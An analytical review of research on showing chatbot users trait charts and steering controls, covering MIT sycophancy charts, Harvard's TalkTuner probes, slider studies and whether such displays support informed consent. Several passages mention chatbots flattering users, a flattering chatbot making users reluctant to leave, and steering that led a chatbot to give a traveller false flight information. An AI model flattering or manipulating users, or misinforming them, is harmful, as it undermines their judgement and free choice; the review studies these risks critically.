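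Accurate information about a model's internal state can improve trust, at least when people are judging factual answers. Steyvers, Tejeda, Karny and colleagues studied this in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2025). People who read the models' ordinary explanations overestimated how often the answers were right, and longer explanations made them more confident even though the answers were no more accurate. When the researchers matched the wording of the explanations to the model's internal confidence, people became better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Their trust moved closer to the quality of the answers because the wording now contained real information about it. A trait chart could work in the same way, but only if its scores predict behaviour well.

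### Does calling it a brain scan add authority?

Pataranutaporn's comparison of the chart to a brain scan could give the chart more authority than the evidence supports. In *The Seductive Allure of Neuroscience Explanations* (2008), Weisberg, Keil and colleagues gave people good and bad explanations of psychological findings. Half the explanations included a statement about the brain that was irrelevant to the logic. Ordinary adults and students on a neuroscience course found explanations more satisfying when they included such a statement, especially if the explanation was bad. Neuroscience experts did not.

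Later research supports the effect of neuroscience text more than the effect of brain images. *Superfluous Neuroscience Information Makes Explanations of Psychological Phenomena More Appealing* (Fernandez-Duque, Evans and colleagues, 2015) reproduced the effect of irrelevant text and found that brain images added nothing to it. In *On the (Non)Persuasive Power of a Brain Image* (2013), Michael, Newman and colleagues ran ten experiments to test an earlier claim that a picture of a brain makes a news article more convincing. They concluded that the picture makes little or no difference.

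*Neuroscience Explanations Really Do Satisfy* (Bennett and McLaughlin, 2024) combined 60 experiments and found a small but reliable average effect. The effect was stronger on people's satisfaction and sense of understanding than on how convincing they found a claim or on their verdicts as mock jurors. The ratings of the MIT chart are mostly of the kind more susceptible to this effect, since people said how far the chart helped them understand and whether they would like to see it again.

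An explanation may not need to mention the brain to have this effect. In *The Seductive Allure Is a Reductive Allure* (2016), Hopkins, Weisberg and Taylor found that people generally prefer explanations that mention smaller or more basic parts, even when that information is irrelevant. For example, an explanation of social behaviour may seem better if it refers to psychology. "Neural activations" sound more basic than "the instructions you wrote", so mentioning them could have some of the same appeal.

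The comparison with this research is limited because trait scores are measurements that bear on the chatbot's behaviour, whereas the brain statements in these experiments were deliberately irrelevant. Pataranutaporn also used the metaphor in an interview, and the papers do not mention it among the materials participants saw, so it probably did not affect either trust result. If companies adopt such charts, however, how they describe them will matter. Researchers could test the effect of the description on trust by showing people the same chart as a "brain scan", as a reading of the model's internal activity, or as a computer's estimate based on the prompt.

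### When comfort is reasonable

An increase in trust may not always need to come with better predictions. Karny and colleagues (2025) argue that their chart built trust without making people overconfident, through "procedural transparency", by showing them how their instructions translate into activity inside the model. On this view, people can reasonably feel more at ease with a process they have seen, even if they still cannot predict what the chatbot will do next.

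The argument has some support. *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* draws on the sociologist Niklas Luhmann, who described trust as a strategy for making decisions with incomplete information. Nobody can check everything a chatbot might say, so people must also judge whoever built it. A patient may feel safer in a hospital that publishes its infection rates, even if they cannot work out the risk of a particular operation. Similarly, a developer that measures sycophancy and shows users the result gives them reason to think it takes the problem seriously.

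People also seem to value seeing how a decision was made when they dislike the outcome. Kizilcec's *How Much Information?* (2016) tested this in an online course where students graded one another's work. Students who received a lower grade than they expected trusted the grading system less, unless they saw an explanation of how it worked. Adding further detail about their own scores removed this benefit. Explanations made no difference to students whose grades met their expectations. If the same holds for chatbots, a chart should matter most to people whose chatbot disappoints them. Most people in the 2026 MIT paper's first experiment were satisfied, so it was poorly suited to detecting this effect.

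Trust can become more accurate without leading to better decisions. In *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration in AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2020), Zhang, Liao and Bellamy showed people how confident an AI was in each prediction. According to Palod and colleagues, people's trust came to match the AI's reliability more closely, but their decisions did not improve, because they still could not tell which of several equally confident predictions were wrong. More accurate trust is still a benefit, even when decisions do not improve.

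The argument from comfort has two weaknesses when applied to the MIT charts. First, many people in the chart group never changed their prompt, so they saw a result and an explanation of how to read it, but had no chance to see how different instructions produce different scores. Second, openness is evidence of good faith only if a careless or dishonest developer would find it hard to imitate. Anyone can draw a sunburst chart, and users can't tell whether its numbers came from the model, whereas auditors can check a hospital's infection rates.

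Users who feel comfortable with the process may also feel more comfortable with the chatbot itself. The survey in the first experiment asked about trust in the model, but not about trust in the chart or the developer. A user who thinks the developer has been open has a reason to trust the developer, but that openness doesn't show that the chatbot's next answer will be honest. Separate questions about the developer, the chart and the chatbot would show whether people judge them separately.

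In the second experiment, trust stayed flat among people who had a chart and rose slightly among those who didn't. Flat trust is likewise an improvement only if the people without a chart were wrong to become more trusting. If nothing bad happened during their twenty minutes with two chatbots, a small rise in trust may have been sensible.

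## What changes when users can also alter what they are shown?

The MIT charts show people a forecast but give them no direct way to change it. In the first experiment, participants could only rewrite their prompts, and those with a chart did not do so noticeably more often than those without one. The Harvard dashboard, TalkTuner, has buttons that change the model's picture of the user, which changes the chatbot's answers. People who tried it valued the buttons and used them to find stereotyped answers that the display alone would not have exposed. But research on other controls shows that people can feel in control of settings that do nothing, and they may feel no more in control when the settings work.

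### How TalkTuner reads and changes the picture of the user

Chen and colleagues published TalkTuner in 2024, before either MIT chart. They built it on LLaMa2Chat-13B, a Meta model several generations older than the ones people use now.

To read the model's picture of the user, they trained linear probes, simple classifiers that each look for one category, such as "female" or "older adult". A probe multiplies every activation by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability:

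p = σ(**x**·**θ**), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here **x** is the list of activations and **θ** is the list of weights. The function σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, and a total of zero gives 0.5. With activations (2, 1) and weights (1.5, −1), the total is 2 × 1.5 + 1 × (−1) = 2, which gives a probability of 0.88, or 88% on the dashboard. Each category has its own probe, so the percentages for "male" and "female" need not add up to 100.

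The probe's weights define a direction in activation space, as a trait vector does. But the software finds this direction by adjusting the weights until the probe sorts a set of examples correctly, rather than by subtracting averages.

Chen and colleagues needed example conversations with users whose age, gender, education and socioeconomic status were known. They found no suitable collection of real ones, so they had GPT-3.5 and LLaMa2Chat generate 13,900, each with an imaginary user of a given type. To check the labels, they had GPT-4 guess the users' attributes from the text. Its guesses matched the intended label for 88% of the conversations about age, 93% for gender and 95% for socioeconomic status, but it could seldom infer a user's education.

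To take a reading, the software adds an unfinished sentence after the user's last message, such as "I think the gender of this user is", and applies the probe to the activations at that sentence's final token. On invented conversations not used in training, the probes were right 94% to 98% of the time. Asking the model directly worked much worse, because it declined to guess the user's gender in 88% of conversations. In one case the researchers traced layer by layer, the middle layers pointed to the correct gender, but the last two layers overrode it.

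The buttons work by steering. If someone clicks the arrow for "male", the software adds a multiple of the "male" direction to the model's activations, and the chatbot rewrites its last reply. The rest of the conversation stays the same.

### Why the best readings did not give the best controls

Chen and colleagues found that steering worked better along directions from a second set of probes, called control probes, than along the directions best suited to reading the model's activations. They trained the control probes on the activations at the end of the user's message, where the model is about to deal with the request.

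To compare the two sets, the researchers wrote 30 questions for each attribute, such as how to style your hair for a formal event. The model answered each question twice, steered towards opposite groups, and GPT-4 judged which answer was aimed at which group. Guessing would be right half the time.

| | Age | Gender | Education | Socioeconomic status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading accuracy, reading probes | 0.98 | 0.94 | 0.96 | 0.97 |
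| Reading accuracy, control probes | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.93 | 0.95 |
| Steering success, reading probes | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.87 | 0.93 |
| Steering success, control probes | 1.00 | 0.93 | 1.00 | 0.97 |

The reading probes were slightly better than the control probes at reading and clearly worse at steering. For a single attribute the gap is only a few questions (for gender, the reading probes succeeded on 24 and the control probes on 28), but over all 120 questions the totals are 105 and 117, a difference that chance is unlikely to explain. The comparison may still be somewhat unfair to the reading probes. The researchers chose the layers and the strength of the push by testing a few other questions, apparently with the control probes, and then moved the activations the same distance along the reading direction.

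The researchers suggest two reasons why the control probes steer the chatbot more fully than the reading probes. First, the control probes were trained on the model's activations as it prepared to answer many kinds of request, while the reading probes were trained on a single artificial task, completing a sentence about the user. Second, the reading probes may push the activations into a region where they seldom lie, and the model may respond only partly there. A plot of the age conversations suggests that moving a younger user's activations along the reading direction has this effect, whereas the control direction keeps them among the activations of real or invented older users. When the researchers used the reading probe to steer towards a wealthy user, the chatbot recommended luxury cars but kept its ordinary greeting. With the control probe, it also changed the greeting to "Good day to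 you, sir/madam!"

The control probes were less accurate than the reading probes at identifying gender, scoring 0.70 against 0.85 on comments from 3,044 Reddit users whose gender was known. A dashboard therefore needs one set of directions for its display and another for its buttons, and developers have to test both. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility* (2025) describes a similar gap for features found with sparse autoencoders, tools that break activations into simpler parts that people can label. An accurate "sycophantic" wedge in the MIT charts would not guarantee that a sycophancy slider worked.

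Steering can also change more than the user wants. When someone asked about travel to Hawaii, the chatbot first suggested direct and connecting flights. After the researchers set the user's socioeconomic status to low, it replied that no direct flights were available. GPT-4's test would count this as a success because the answer suits a stereotype of a poorer traveller, but a real traveller would have received false information.

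### What 19 people did with the dashboard

The Harvard study was mainly meant to gather design ideas. All 19 participants had a degree, nine of them a doctorate, and 16 were students or researchers. They thought aloud while asking the chatbot for a party outfit, a holiday itinerary and an exercise plan. They used an ordinary chat window for one task, a dashboard without buttons for another, and the full dashboard for the third.

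After six turns of conversation, the dashboard was right about participants' age, gender and education 78% of the time on average. Eight people were surprised that the model had a profile of them at all, or that it was so accurate. However, all the participants had been to college and, assuming that neither of the two oldest was over 64, all belonged to the same broad age category. A dashboard that labelled everyone a college-educated adult woman would have done better, at 86%.

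A label can be wrong even when the probe works, because the model itself may have the wrong picture of the user. One man saw "female" on the dashboard while the chatbot was suggesting dresses. The label was wrong, but it matched the assumption behind the chatbot's answers. Chen and colleagues saw this several times, but they did not measure how often the display matched the model's behaviour in these conversations. That figure would be more useful to a user who wants to understand the answers than how often the label is right about the user.

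Averaged over all turns, the dashboard's accuracy was 70.4% for men and 58.6% for women. It rose steadily for men as they talked but hardly improved for women. After one woman wrote that she didn't own any dresses, the dashboard labelled her a man with little schooling. It labelled another woman male after she mentioned that she enjoyed outdoor activities. The researchers acknowledge that the gap could be due to chance, as there were only 11 women and 8 men, but the individual mistakes follow familiar stereotypes. Weaver (2025), in *Inside the Black Box*, reports that some participants at a Harvard workshop on interpretability also thought that probes can reflect stereotypes more than insight.

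Participants still wanted the dashboard. On a scale from 1 to 7, they rated their desire to see the information in future at 6.11 on average, and their desire to use the buttons at 6.00. Five people preferred the buttons to prompting because they didn't have to type out their details again. Seven had privacy concerns, and five said it was uncomfortable to see what the chatbot inferred about them. One participant said a poor person might find it unpleasant to set their own status to "low". Another would rather see and adjust the model's picture of them than have it stay hidden.

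The buttons also let users test how the model's assumptions affected its advice. Someone who saw "female" on the dashboard could switch it to "male" and see how the answer changed. Nearly half the participants found biased answers, many of them by experimenting in this way. When one man set his status to "low", the chatbot cut his ten-day trip to the Maldives to eight days. Three people got longer or more detailed answers when the setting was "male", and one woman was sad that the settings that produced a better answer did not match who she was.

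These comparisons are rougher than they look. A button sets an assumption to 0% or 100%, so the two answers may differ more than the answers a typical man and woman would get. A participant who compares two answers also can't tell a consistent bias from an accident of wording. Checking a suspected bias would take many questions and repeated answers, which is more a job for researchers than for users.

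Ten participants linked their trust in the chatbot to whether the dashboard described them correctly, and several trusted the chatbot less after discovering stereotypes. Basing trust on what the dashboard shows is better than trusting a chatbot more whenever a chart is present, although a correct guess about a user's age is weak evidence that the chatbot's travel advice is good.

The study does not show which of these reactions came from seeing the information and which came from controlling it, because participants filled in questionnaires after using the ordinary chat and the full dashboard, but not after using the version without buttons. They were significantly more willing to use the full dashboard again than the ordinary chat, but they did not rate the display alone. The paper describes randomising the tasks but not the order of the interfaces, so familiarity with the chatbot may have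 affected the later ratings.

### Experiments that separate information from control

Kocielnik, Amershi and Bennett (2019), in *Will You Accept an Imperfect AI*, tested information and control as alternatives. They built an email assistant that highlighted sentences asking for a meeting, and deliberately made it right only half the time. In pretests, people expected it to be right about 75% of the time. The researchers tried three ways of preparing people before they used it:

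- a gauge that stated the assistant's accuracy
- examples that helped people understand how it recognised a request
- a slider that set how readily it would flag a sentence

Kocielnik and colleagues ran two studies, with 150 and 400 people, and report that all three techniques were effective. The preparation raised satisfaction and acceptance when the assistant was tuned to avoid false alarms. Without it, people liked that version less than an equally accurate one tuned to avoid missing requests. The researchers think this is because a wrong highlight is easier to deal with than a missed meeting.

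Two of the three techniques gave people no control, so advance information alone can make a flawed system more acceptable. Kocielnik and colleagues used a theory in which satisfaction depends on the gap between what people expect and what they get, so a truthful warning should prevent disappointment. An unflattering trait chart might do the same for a flawed chatbot. The slider could not fix the assistant either, because a threshold of this kind mostly exchanges one type of error for another. Greater acceptance is good only if an assistant that is wrong half the time is still worth using.

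Wildemann and Ambach (2026), in *Trust by Context, Not by Design*, varied information and control independently. They had 205 people in Switzerland ask a chatbot about upcoming ballots, then invited them to donate their anonymised conversations to train an open-source model. Some saw a "nutrition label" describing where the model and its data came from and how the project protected privacy. Some had to fill in a dashboard to choose what they would share, for which purposes, where the data would be stored and for how long. Some got both, and the rest got only a short text. The dashboard let people control their data but not the chatbot's behaviour, so the experiment is only indirect evidence about trait charts.

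The dashboard raised people's sense of control from 4.35 to 4.84 on a six-point scale (p = .010). The label barely changed how well informed they felt (4.67 without it, 4.83 with it, p = .48), probably because the short text had already satisfied them. A familiar format does not by itself make people feel better informed, which is a reason for caution about presenting trait charts as nutritional labels.

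Neither feature measurably changed the decision to donate. Between 90% and 93% of users donated in all four groups. Wildemann and Ambach argue from a Bayesian analysis that the features had no effect, but they also say that the high rates left too little variation to detect one. The second statement is safer, because a rough calculation from their figures puts the dashboard's effect on donations anywhere between a fall of about 5 percentage points and a rise of about 10.

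People did use the dashboard to set limits. About two thirds of those with the dashboard restricted their data to academic research, and about 60% wanted it deleted once the research was finished. A yes-or-no choice would not have recorded these preferences. People with the dashboard also saw more risk in donating, rating it about 3.3 out of 6 on average, compared with 2.9 among those without it. Wildemann and Ambach report no test of that difference, and a rough test gives a p-value of about .04, so it may be due to chance. If it is real, having to choose where their data will be stored may remind people that something could go wrong with it.

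### Feeling in control of nothing

The Swiss dashboard did not control anything. The researchers only simulated the donation and never stored the conversations, and they told participants this at the end. People's sense of control rose because they had made choices, whether or not those choices had any effect.

In *The Illusion of Control*, Vaccaro and colleagues (2018) used interviews and an online experiment to study controls on social media feeds, where users find it hard to judge whether a setting works. People were more satisfied with a feed that had controls than with one that didn't, even when the controls did not work. For example, a slider that was supposed to adjust the popularity of the posts raised satisfaction even though it put them in random order. When a feed did not match their expectations, people often blamed themselves.

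TalkTuner's buttons work, at least as judged by GPT-4, and participants could see the answers change. But seeing a change doesn't prove that the buttons had the intended effect. A chatbot that rewrites its reply after a click will nearly always produce something different, and a user who has just clicked "older adult" will look for signs that the new reply is meant for one. Chen and colleagues asked participants whether the replies had changed as they expected, but had no comparison group whose buttons rewrote the reply without steering the model. Such a group would show how much of people's appreciation of the buttons depends on real steering.

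People's wish for some influence can also lead to better decisions. In forecasting experiments that paid for accuracy, participants could rely on their own judgement or on an imperfect algorithm that was usually better. They chose the algorithm considerably more often when they could adjust its forecasts, and their results improved. Even tiny adjustments were enough to make them choose it more often. This control helped because the algorithm usually forecast better than they did, but it could also make people more willing to rely on a bad algorithm.

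### Sliders for writing and planning

Two studies from 2025 and 2026 gave lay users sliders that steer a model. Both compared the sliders with ordinary prompting, but neither used them to warn people about a chatbot.

*DimSteer* (Mallavarapu and Gu, 2026) uses sliders for editing text. The software has a small model write 30 versions of a draft, finds the directions in activation space along which the versions differ most, and offers up to three of these as sliders. A second language model names the sliders by comparing versions from opposite ends of each one. For a message asking colleagues to help with a crashed system, the sliders were "Urgency", "Formality" and "Directness". Users can also request other sliders, which the software builds much as the MIT group builds a trait vector.

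Sixteen people, all of whom already used AI tools for writing, revised five texts with the sliders and the same five by prompting.

| Median rating (1 to 7) or average time | Prompting | Sliders |
|---|---|---|
| Mental demand | 5 | 2 |
| Effort | 6 | 2 |
| Frustration | 5 | 2 |
| Perceived success | 6 | 6 |
| Minutes per task | 5.72 | 3.22 |

The sliders made the work feel easier and go faster, but participants did not think they had done it better. Nobody else rated the quality of the texts. Participants could also easily tell which interface was new, which may have made their ratings more generous.

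Most participants said that the sliders offered changes they wanted but wouldn't have thought to ask for. This is the study's most relevant finding for disclosure, because it suggests that showing people how a model's output can vary helps them work out what they want. The finding is probably overstated, because participants wrote down their intentions before they saw the sliders, and in some cases a slider only named what they had already written. One person had wanted a message to be "more straight to the point" and then recognised this as "Directness". The experiment also has the same gap as TalkTuner's. No group saw the names without the sliders, although someone who had only read the word "Directness" could have typed it into a prompt.

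In *Steerable Chatbots*, 14 people planned gifts, holidays and meals with four versions of a chatbot. The first had a slider. The second worked out a setting from people's choices between pairs of answers before the chat. The third adjusted itself according to how satisfied their messages sounded, and showed them the current setting. People could steer the fourth only through their prompts. To measure how luxurious or cheap each reply was, for example, software compared it with restaurant reviews. The researchers then correlated the results with the preferences people had stated beforehand.

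| Version | Correlation between stated preference and replies |
|---|---|
| Slider | 0.46 |
| Choosing between pairs | 0.59 |
| Learning from messages | 0.26 (not significant) |
| Prompting only | 0.11 (not significant) |

The slider and the choice between pairs seem to have matched people's tastes better than prompting. Yet participants did not report significantly more control over any of the steered versions, more satisfaction with them or more willingness to use them. This is the reverse of the placebo result, where people were satisfied although the control did not work. With 14 participants, however, the steering study could have missed a fairly large difference in how people felt.

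The evidence of a better match is also weaker than the correlations suggest. Their p-values are possible only if the researchers counted each turn of a conversation separately, but turns from the same person are not independent evidence. The highest correlation came from the version in which people set the chatbot up by choosing between pairs. The resulting setting had almost no relationship with what the replies expressed (0.04), so steering can hardly explain why the replies suited them. One participant ended up with a setting close to the cheap end and had to ask repeatedly for designer brands. People may have got what they wanted by correcting the chatbot in words.

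The interviews help explain the mixed ratings, because participants wanted different things. Some enjoyed moving the slider and said being in control was very important to them. Others preferred to talk and let the chatbot work out the rest. The version that learned from users' messages showed its current setting but offered no direct way to change it, much like TalkTuner without buttons. Among those who disliked this version, one felt judged by what it might have inferred, and two wanted to be able to edit the inference.

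### What a slider changes besides its label

A faulty slider makes the chatbot itself worse, whereas a chart can be wrong without affecting the chatbot. When DimSteer's users were asked whether the sliders changed only what their labels described, their median rating was 4.5 out of 7, not significantly above the midpoint. Most of them turned on a view that marked the differences between versions, which gave them a chance to spot side effects. In a conversation, there is usually no earlier version to compare with.

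Stronger steering brings larger side effects. In *The Effectiveness of Style Vectors for Steering Large Language Models* (2026), 190 people rated texts steered towards six emotions. They noticed five of the emotions more strongly as the steering increased, but beyond a certain strength, which varied with the emotion, the text became harder to understand. The raters did not control the steering themselves. Someone with a slider would need to know where to stop, or a developer would have to limit its range, as the researchers did in *Steerable Chatbots*.

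Prompting often damages a model's output less than steering does. *What Can We Actually Steer* (2025) compares the two methods across many kinds of behaviour and reports an average coherence score of 49.3 for steered text, against about 88 for prompted text. Steered models also tended to drift away from the question. For personality traits, however, steering did at least as well as prompting, which is encouraging for anyone who wants to turn a trait chart into a set of sliders.

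It worked equally well for harmful dispositions, so the same kind of slider could make a chatbot more dangerous as easily as safer. A sycophancy slider would let a wary user ask for franker answers, but it would also let someone who enjoys flattery ask for more of it. The chart would then accurately show the increased sycophancy as a long red wedge.

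## Does seeing this information amount to informed consent?

Seeing a trait chart before using a chatbot is not enough for informed consent. A chart can supply some of the information consent requires, but people must also understand it and be free to act on it. The experiments suggest at best a small improvement in understanding, and participants had no option to turn a chatbot down because of what they saw.

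### The argument from trust to consent

Karny and colleagues (2025) make their case for consent in a short passage near the end of their paper. It has five steps:

1. People who used the chart trusted their chatbot more.
2. They were no more confident that they could predict its behaviour.
3. The chart therefore built trust without inflating people's sense of control.
4. Forecasts based on a model's internals may allow more informed decisions about using AI, even when its behaviour remains hard to predict.
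5. Transparency can therefore be valuable "not because it guarantees control, but because it supports informed consent".

The conclusion depends on step 4, which the experiment did not test. Even if the rise in trust were well established, it would do little to support the conclusion, because trust is not part of consent. A patient can agree to an operation by a surgeon they distrust, or trust a surgeon completely without knowing what she plans to do. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent*, the consent requirement replaced a medical culture based on trust in doctors' decisions. A chart that increased people's trust without improving their understanding would be a step back towards that culture.

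The finding about confidence is more useful to the argument, because some philosophers hold that consent can be valid even when a person understands little, as long as they know this and choose to go ahead. On this view, someone who thinks "I can't tell how this chatbot will behave, but I'll try it" may well have consented. A chart could then support consent without improving people's predictions, if it made them aware of how limited those predictions are. But people in the first experiment were similarly confident with and without a chart, so there is no sign that it made anyone more aware of those limits.

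A better argument does not depend on trust. People deciding whether to use a chatbot need to know how it is likely to behave, and an accurate chart can show them before they start, so that they can accept or refuse. This argument holds even if the chart discourages people from using the chatbot, but it assumes that they understand the chart and have a real opportunity to refuse.

### What informed consent requires

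Faden and Beauchamp (1986), in *A History and Theory of Informed Consent*, helped to make autonomy, a person's authority over their own decisions, the main justification for consent in medicine. In a later encyclopedia entry, also titled *Informed Consent*, Beauchamp and Faden (1995) give the five elements that writers on medical ethics usually list:

- **Disclosure:** someone tells the person what matters to the decision.
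- **Understanding:** the person grasps what they have heard.
- **Voluntariness:** the person decides without being controlled by others.
- **Competence:** the person is capable of making the decision.
- **Authorisation:** the person gives permission.

Beauchamp and Faden treat the items on this list as components of informed consent. They define informed consent as intentionally authorising someone to do something, with substantial understanding and substantial freedom from control by others. "Substantial" requires more than a signature but less than complete understanding, which nobody achieves.

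Disclosure is only a means to understanding, so it is not part of the definition. A patient who specialises in the disease, for example, may already know everything the doctor would say. Yet many doctors have treated disclosure as the whole of consent. In a 1982 survey of American physicians, only 26% said that informed consent involved a patient giving permission or agreeing to treatment, and only 9% mentioned the patient making a choice. A developer who assumes that showing users a chart is enough for informed consent would be making the same mistake.

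In its second, institutional sense, the term means approval that follows the rules of a hospital, regulator or legal system. Someone can give consent in one sense but not the other. A 15-year-old may understand a treatment and freely agree to it without being able to give legally valid consent. An adult who clicks "I agree" on an unread page may satisfy a company's rules without having authorised anything in the first sense. Karny and colleagues do not say which sense they intend, but their point about more informed decisions only makes sense under the first.

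How much a developer would have to disclose depends on which standard of disclosure applies. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes three that courts have used for doctors. The professional standard requires doctors to disclose whatever is customary in their field. Under it, developers would not owe users a trait chart, because providing one is not customary in their industry. The reasonable person standard requires disclosure of what a reasonable patient would find relevant. For a companion chatbot, that would probably include a strong tendency to flatter but perhaps not its level of formality. The individual standard requires disclosure of what matters to the particular person. Someone who has left a controlling partner may want to know whether a companion chatbot becomes possessive, a trait that neither MIT chart covers.

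### Consent and control

Karny and colleagues are right that consent and control are different, since a person can have either without the other.

| | In medicine | With a chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Consent without control | A patient agrees to an operation and is then unconscious under anaesthetic | A person learns how a chatbot behaves and agrees to use it, but cannot change any settings |
| Control without consent | A patient wakes up attached to a pain pump nobody had mentioned, with a button that sets the dose | An employee has to use the company's chatbot but can adjust its tone |
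| Both | A patient agrees to the pump beforehand and then sets the dose | A person chooses a companion knowing how it behaves, and can adjust it |
| Neither | Staff inject a patient who has refused | A caller reaches a bank's chatbot with no warning, no settings and no other way to get help |

The Harvard dashboard let users control the model's representation of them, but users were not asked before the model began forming it. Even a chart that gives users no control over a chatbot could in principle help them make an informed decision about it.

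To give consent, people need control over whether something happens to them, even if they have none over how it is done. An anaesthetised patient cannot direct the surgeon, but could have refused the operation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the consent requirement as giving patients a veto, and participants in medical research can also withdraw at any point.

An employee could understand a compulsory chatbot perfectly and still have no say in whether to use it. Karny and colleagues blur this distinction between understanding and choice when they end their paper by claiming that "To understand is to have agency."

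### The experiments, element by element

Everyone in the MIT experiments completed an informed consent procedure for taking part in research. They did this before seeing a chart or talking to a chatbot, so it cannot count as consent to using a chatbot with a particular character.

The charts disclosed some information, but they covered only the traits the researchers had chosen and showed percentages without a margin of error. Imperfect scores do not necessarily rule out consent, because patients can validly consent to a new drug whose side effects scientists have not yet discovered. But a doctor who knows that a test is unreliable should say so, and the first MIT chart gave no such warning about its weak hallucination score. Karny and colleagues (2026) acknowledge that a display showing low toxicity while the model behaves toxically would be actively misleading.

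The evidence on understanding is weaker. In the second experiment, people who saw a chart gave ratings modestly closer to the trait scores, which is an improvement in understanding only if the scores are right. Someone might also read "70% sycophantic" accurately without considering what months of constant agreement could do to their judgement. A similar problem in medical research is the therapeutic misconception, in which people join a trial believing that its purpose is to treat them, and overestimate the benefits. Neither experiment included questions about the possible consequences of a model's traits.

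Voluntariness is harder to assess because the participants were paid volunteers, who in the second experiment received $7 for about 35 minutes. A lonely person choosing a companion app may have few other sources of comfort, but a lack of good alternatives does not automatically invalidate consent. If it did, nobody could validly agree to take an unpleasant drug that was their only chance of survival.

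The chatbot itself may affect a person's decision to keep using it. Beauchamp and Faden require that nobody has engineered the person's agreement, and a chatbot that flatters its users may make them reluctant to leave. This is a good reason to provide information before the first message, when the chatbot has not yet influenced the user. But a reassuring chart could also influence the user, especially if it increases trust whatever it shows.

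The experiments included only adults and did not assess their competence to consent. The 2025 paper calls for studies of whether transparency tools help adolescents and people with mental health vulnerabilities, whose competence would be most open to question.

The largest gap is in authorisation. In the first experiment, people who disliked their forecast could rewrite the prompt, but they could not choose a different model or decline a companion without leaving the study. In the second, the researchers assigned the chatbots. No study recorded whether anyone accepted, declined or switched systems because of a disclosure.

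Starting to chat after seeing a chart may not count as tacit consent, because typing a first message has no established meaning as agreement. When a patient silently holds out an arm for a blood test, both sides know that the gesture means consent. Beauchamp and Faden also reject the idea that a patient's silence after disclosure amounts to consent.

The first experiment also fits the idea of consent awkwardly because the participants designed the chatbots themselves. Consent normally means permitting someone else to do something that affects oneself. Someone who approves their own prompt is making a design decision, although they are still exposed to behaviour from the company's model that they did not ask for. People in the second experiment encountered chatbots made by someone else, which is closer to an ordinary consent situation, but they could not decide whether to consent.

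The argument that transparency produces informed consent therefore succeeds only in part. An accurate chart could help with disclosure and understanding, and so "support" consent in a weak sense. But the experiments do not show that seeing a chart made people's consent more informed, because no participant had to choose whether to consent or refuse.

### Consent to something that changes

A chart made before use describes only the chatbot's starting state. P146, a participant in the second experiment, had a fixed chart showing a very slightly empathetic assistant (0.08). When P146 switched to questions about retirement savings, the score fell to −0.65, and it averaged −0.51 over the next nine turns. P146 noticed from the replies that the chatbot seemed "incredibly robotic and uncaring". P234, who used the chart as a guide, hardly changed their ratings after the chat. Those ratings were much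 further from the average scores for the conversation (an error of 0.83) than from the opening scores (0.50). If either participant had agreed to use a chatbot based on the opening chart, the information behind that agreement would soon have been out of date.

Providers can also replace the model behind a chatbot. According to the 2025 paper, the same prompt can produce different personalities in different versions of a model. Trait vectors are specific to one model, so an update would make the old chart obsolete, and the provider would have to build and check new vectors before issuing a new chart.

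Medical researchers have a similar problem with donated tissue and data, which may be useful for years in studies nobody had planned when the donor signed. One solution is to ask donors once for broad permission to use their samples in future research, without asking them to agree to each study. US federal regulations have allowed this since 2018. Bioethicists are usually more suspicious of giving doctors such broad permission over treatment, and prefer patients to keep making decisions as care proceeds.

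Another solution is dynamic consent, which Kaye and colleagues developed for biomedical research in 2015. Wildemann and Ambach explain that it turns a single agreement into a continuing process. People choose which data to share and for what purposes, see how researchers use the data, and can change their choices or withdraw. This addresses two weaknesses of one-time consent: organisations later use data in ways nobody foresaw, and people usually have to accept everything or nothing.

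Renewable consent to a chatbot would require asking users whether they still want to continue. The dynamic display in the second MIT experiment updated its chart but did not include this question. A provider could ask after a model update, or when an unwanted trait had stayed high for several turns. Asking after every message would probably train people to click without reading.

Users could also set their own conditions in advance. Someone might ask for a pause if the sycophancy score stays above 40% for five turns, much as patients use advance directives to say how doctors should treat them later. This would help people who expect to become less critical as they grow attached to a companion. It would depend heavily on accurate scores, since a faulty score could cause a needless pause or fail to flag a harmful conversation.

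Withdrawing consent may also become harder over time. A companion app stays easy to close, but after a hundred days, leaving may mean giving up a relationship the user values and a chatbot that remembers their conversations. An early warning is therefore useful even if it cannot describe everything that follows.

### Why disclosures fail, and what might help

The legal scholars Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider argue in *More Than You Wanted to Know* (2014) that mandatory disclosure generally fails, in fields from lending to medicine, because people do not read the information, understand it or use it. For example, McDonald and Cranor, in a 2008 study that Wildemann and Ambach cite, estimated that reading every online privacy policy a person encounters in a year would take about 76 working days. Most people instead look for signs such as logos, tick marks and colours, which they can rely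 on without understanding the information. Users could easily treat a green and red sunburst the same way.

The MIT experiments cannot show how many people would look at a chart on a real platform, because the researchers made sure participants paid attention. They used a pop-up explanation in the first experiment and attention checks in the second.

A common remedy is a layered notice, which puts the most important facts first and the details a click away. The sunburst chart already does this with pop-up descriptions. Another layer could explain how the software calculates the scores and how often they are wrong. Layering helps people who would read a short notice but not a long one, though it doesn't help those who would read neither. It also gives whoever designs the top layer a great deal of influence.

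Even people who read a disclosure may not understand it. In medicine, a form that lists every serious risk can become so long that patients understand less. Karny and colleagues propose a standard set of trait disclosures for all chatbot platforms, so that people would only need to learn to read one format.

But a common format would not make the numbers comparable. The MIT percentages are relative to the extremes of one model, so 60% could mean something quite different in another. A useful standard would need a scale tied to behaviour, such as how often a chatbot endorses a user's mistaken belief in a fixed set of test conversations. Even a well-designed label may not make people feel better informed, as the Swiss experiment on data donation showed.

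Lack of alternatives is a separate problem. In *Privacy Self-Management and the Consent Dilemma* (2013), the legal scholar Daniel Solove argues that people cannot realistically manage their privacy by making separate decisions about every organisation that collects their data. Many must also either accept a company's terms or go without the service, and better explanations cannot solve this. A trait chart would be more useful if people could compare several chatbots before choosing, or keep the same service with a character that flatters them less.

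In 1998, Schneider objected to medical consent, pointing out that many patients would rather leave certain decisions to their doctors. Defenders of consent reply that it is a right and not a duty, so patients can waive it. A chatbot user could likewise skip the chart, provided they can return to it later and stop using the chatbot at any time.

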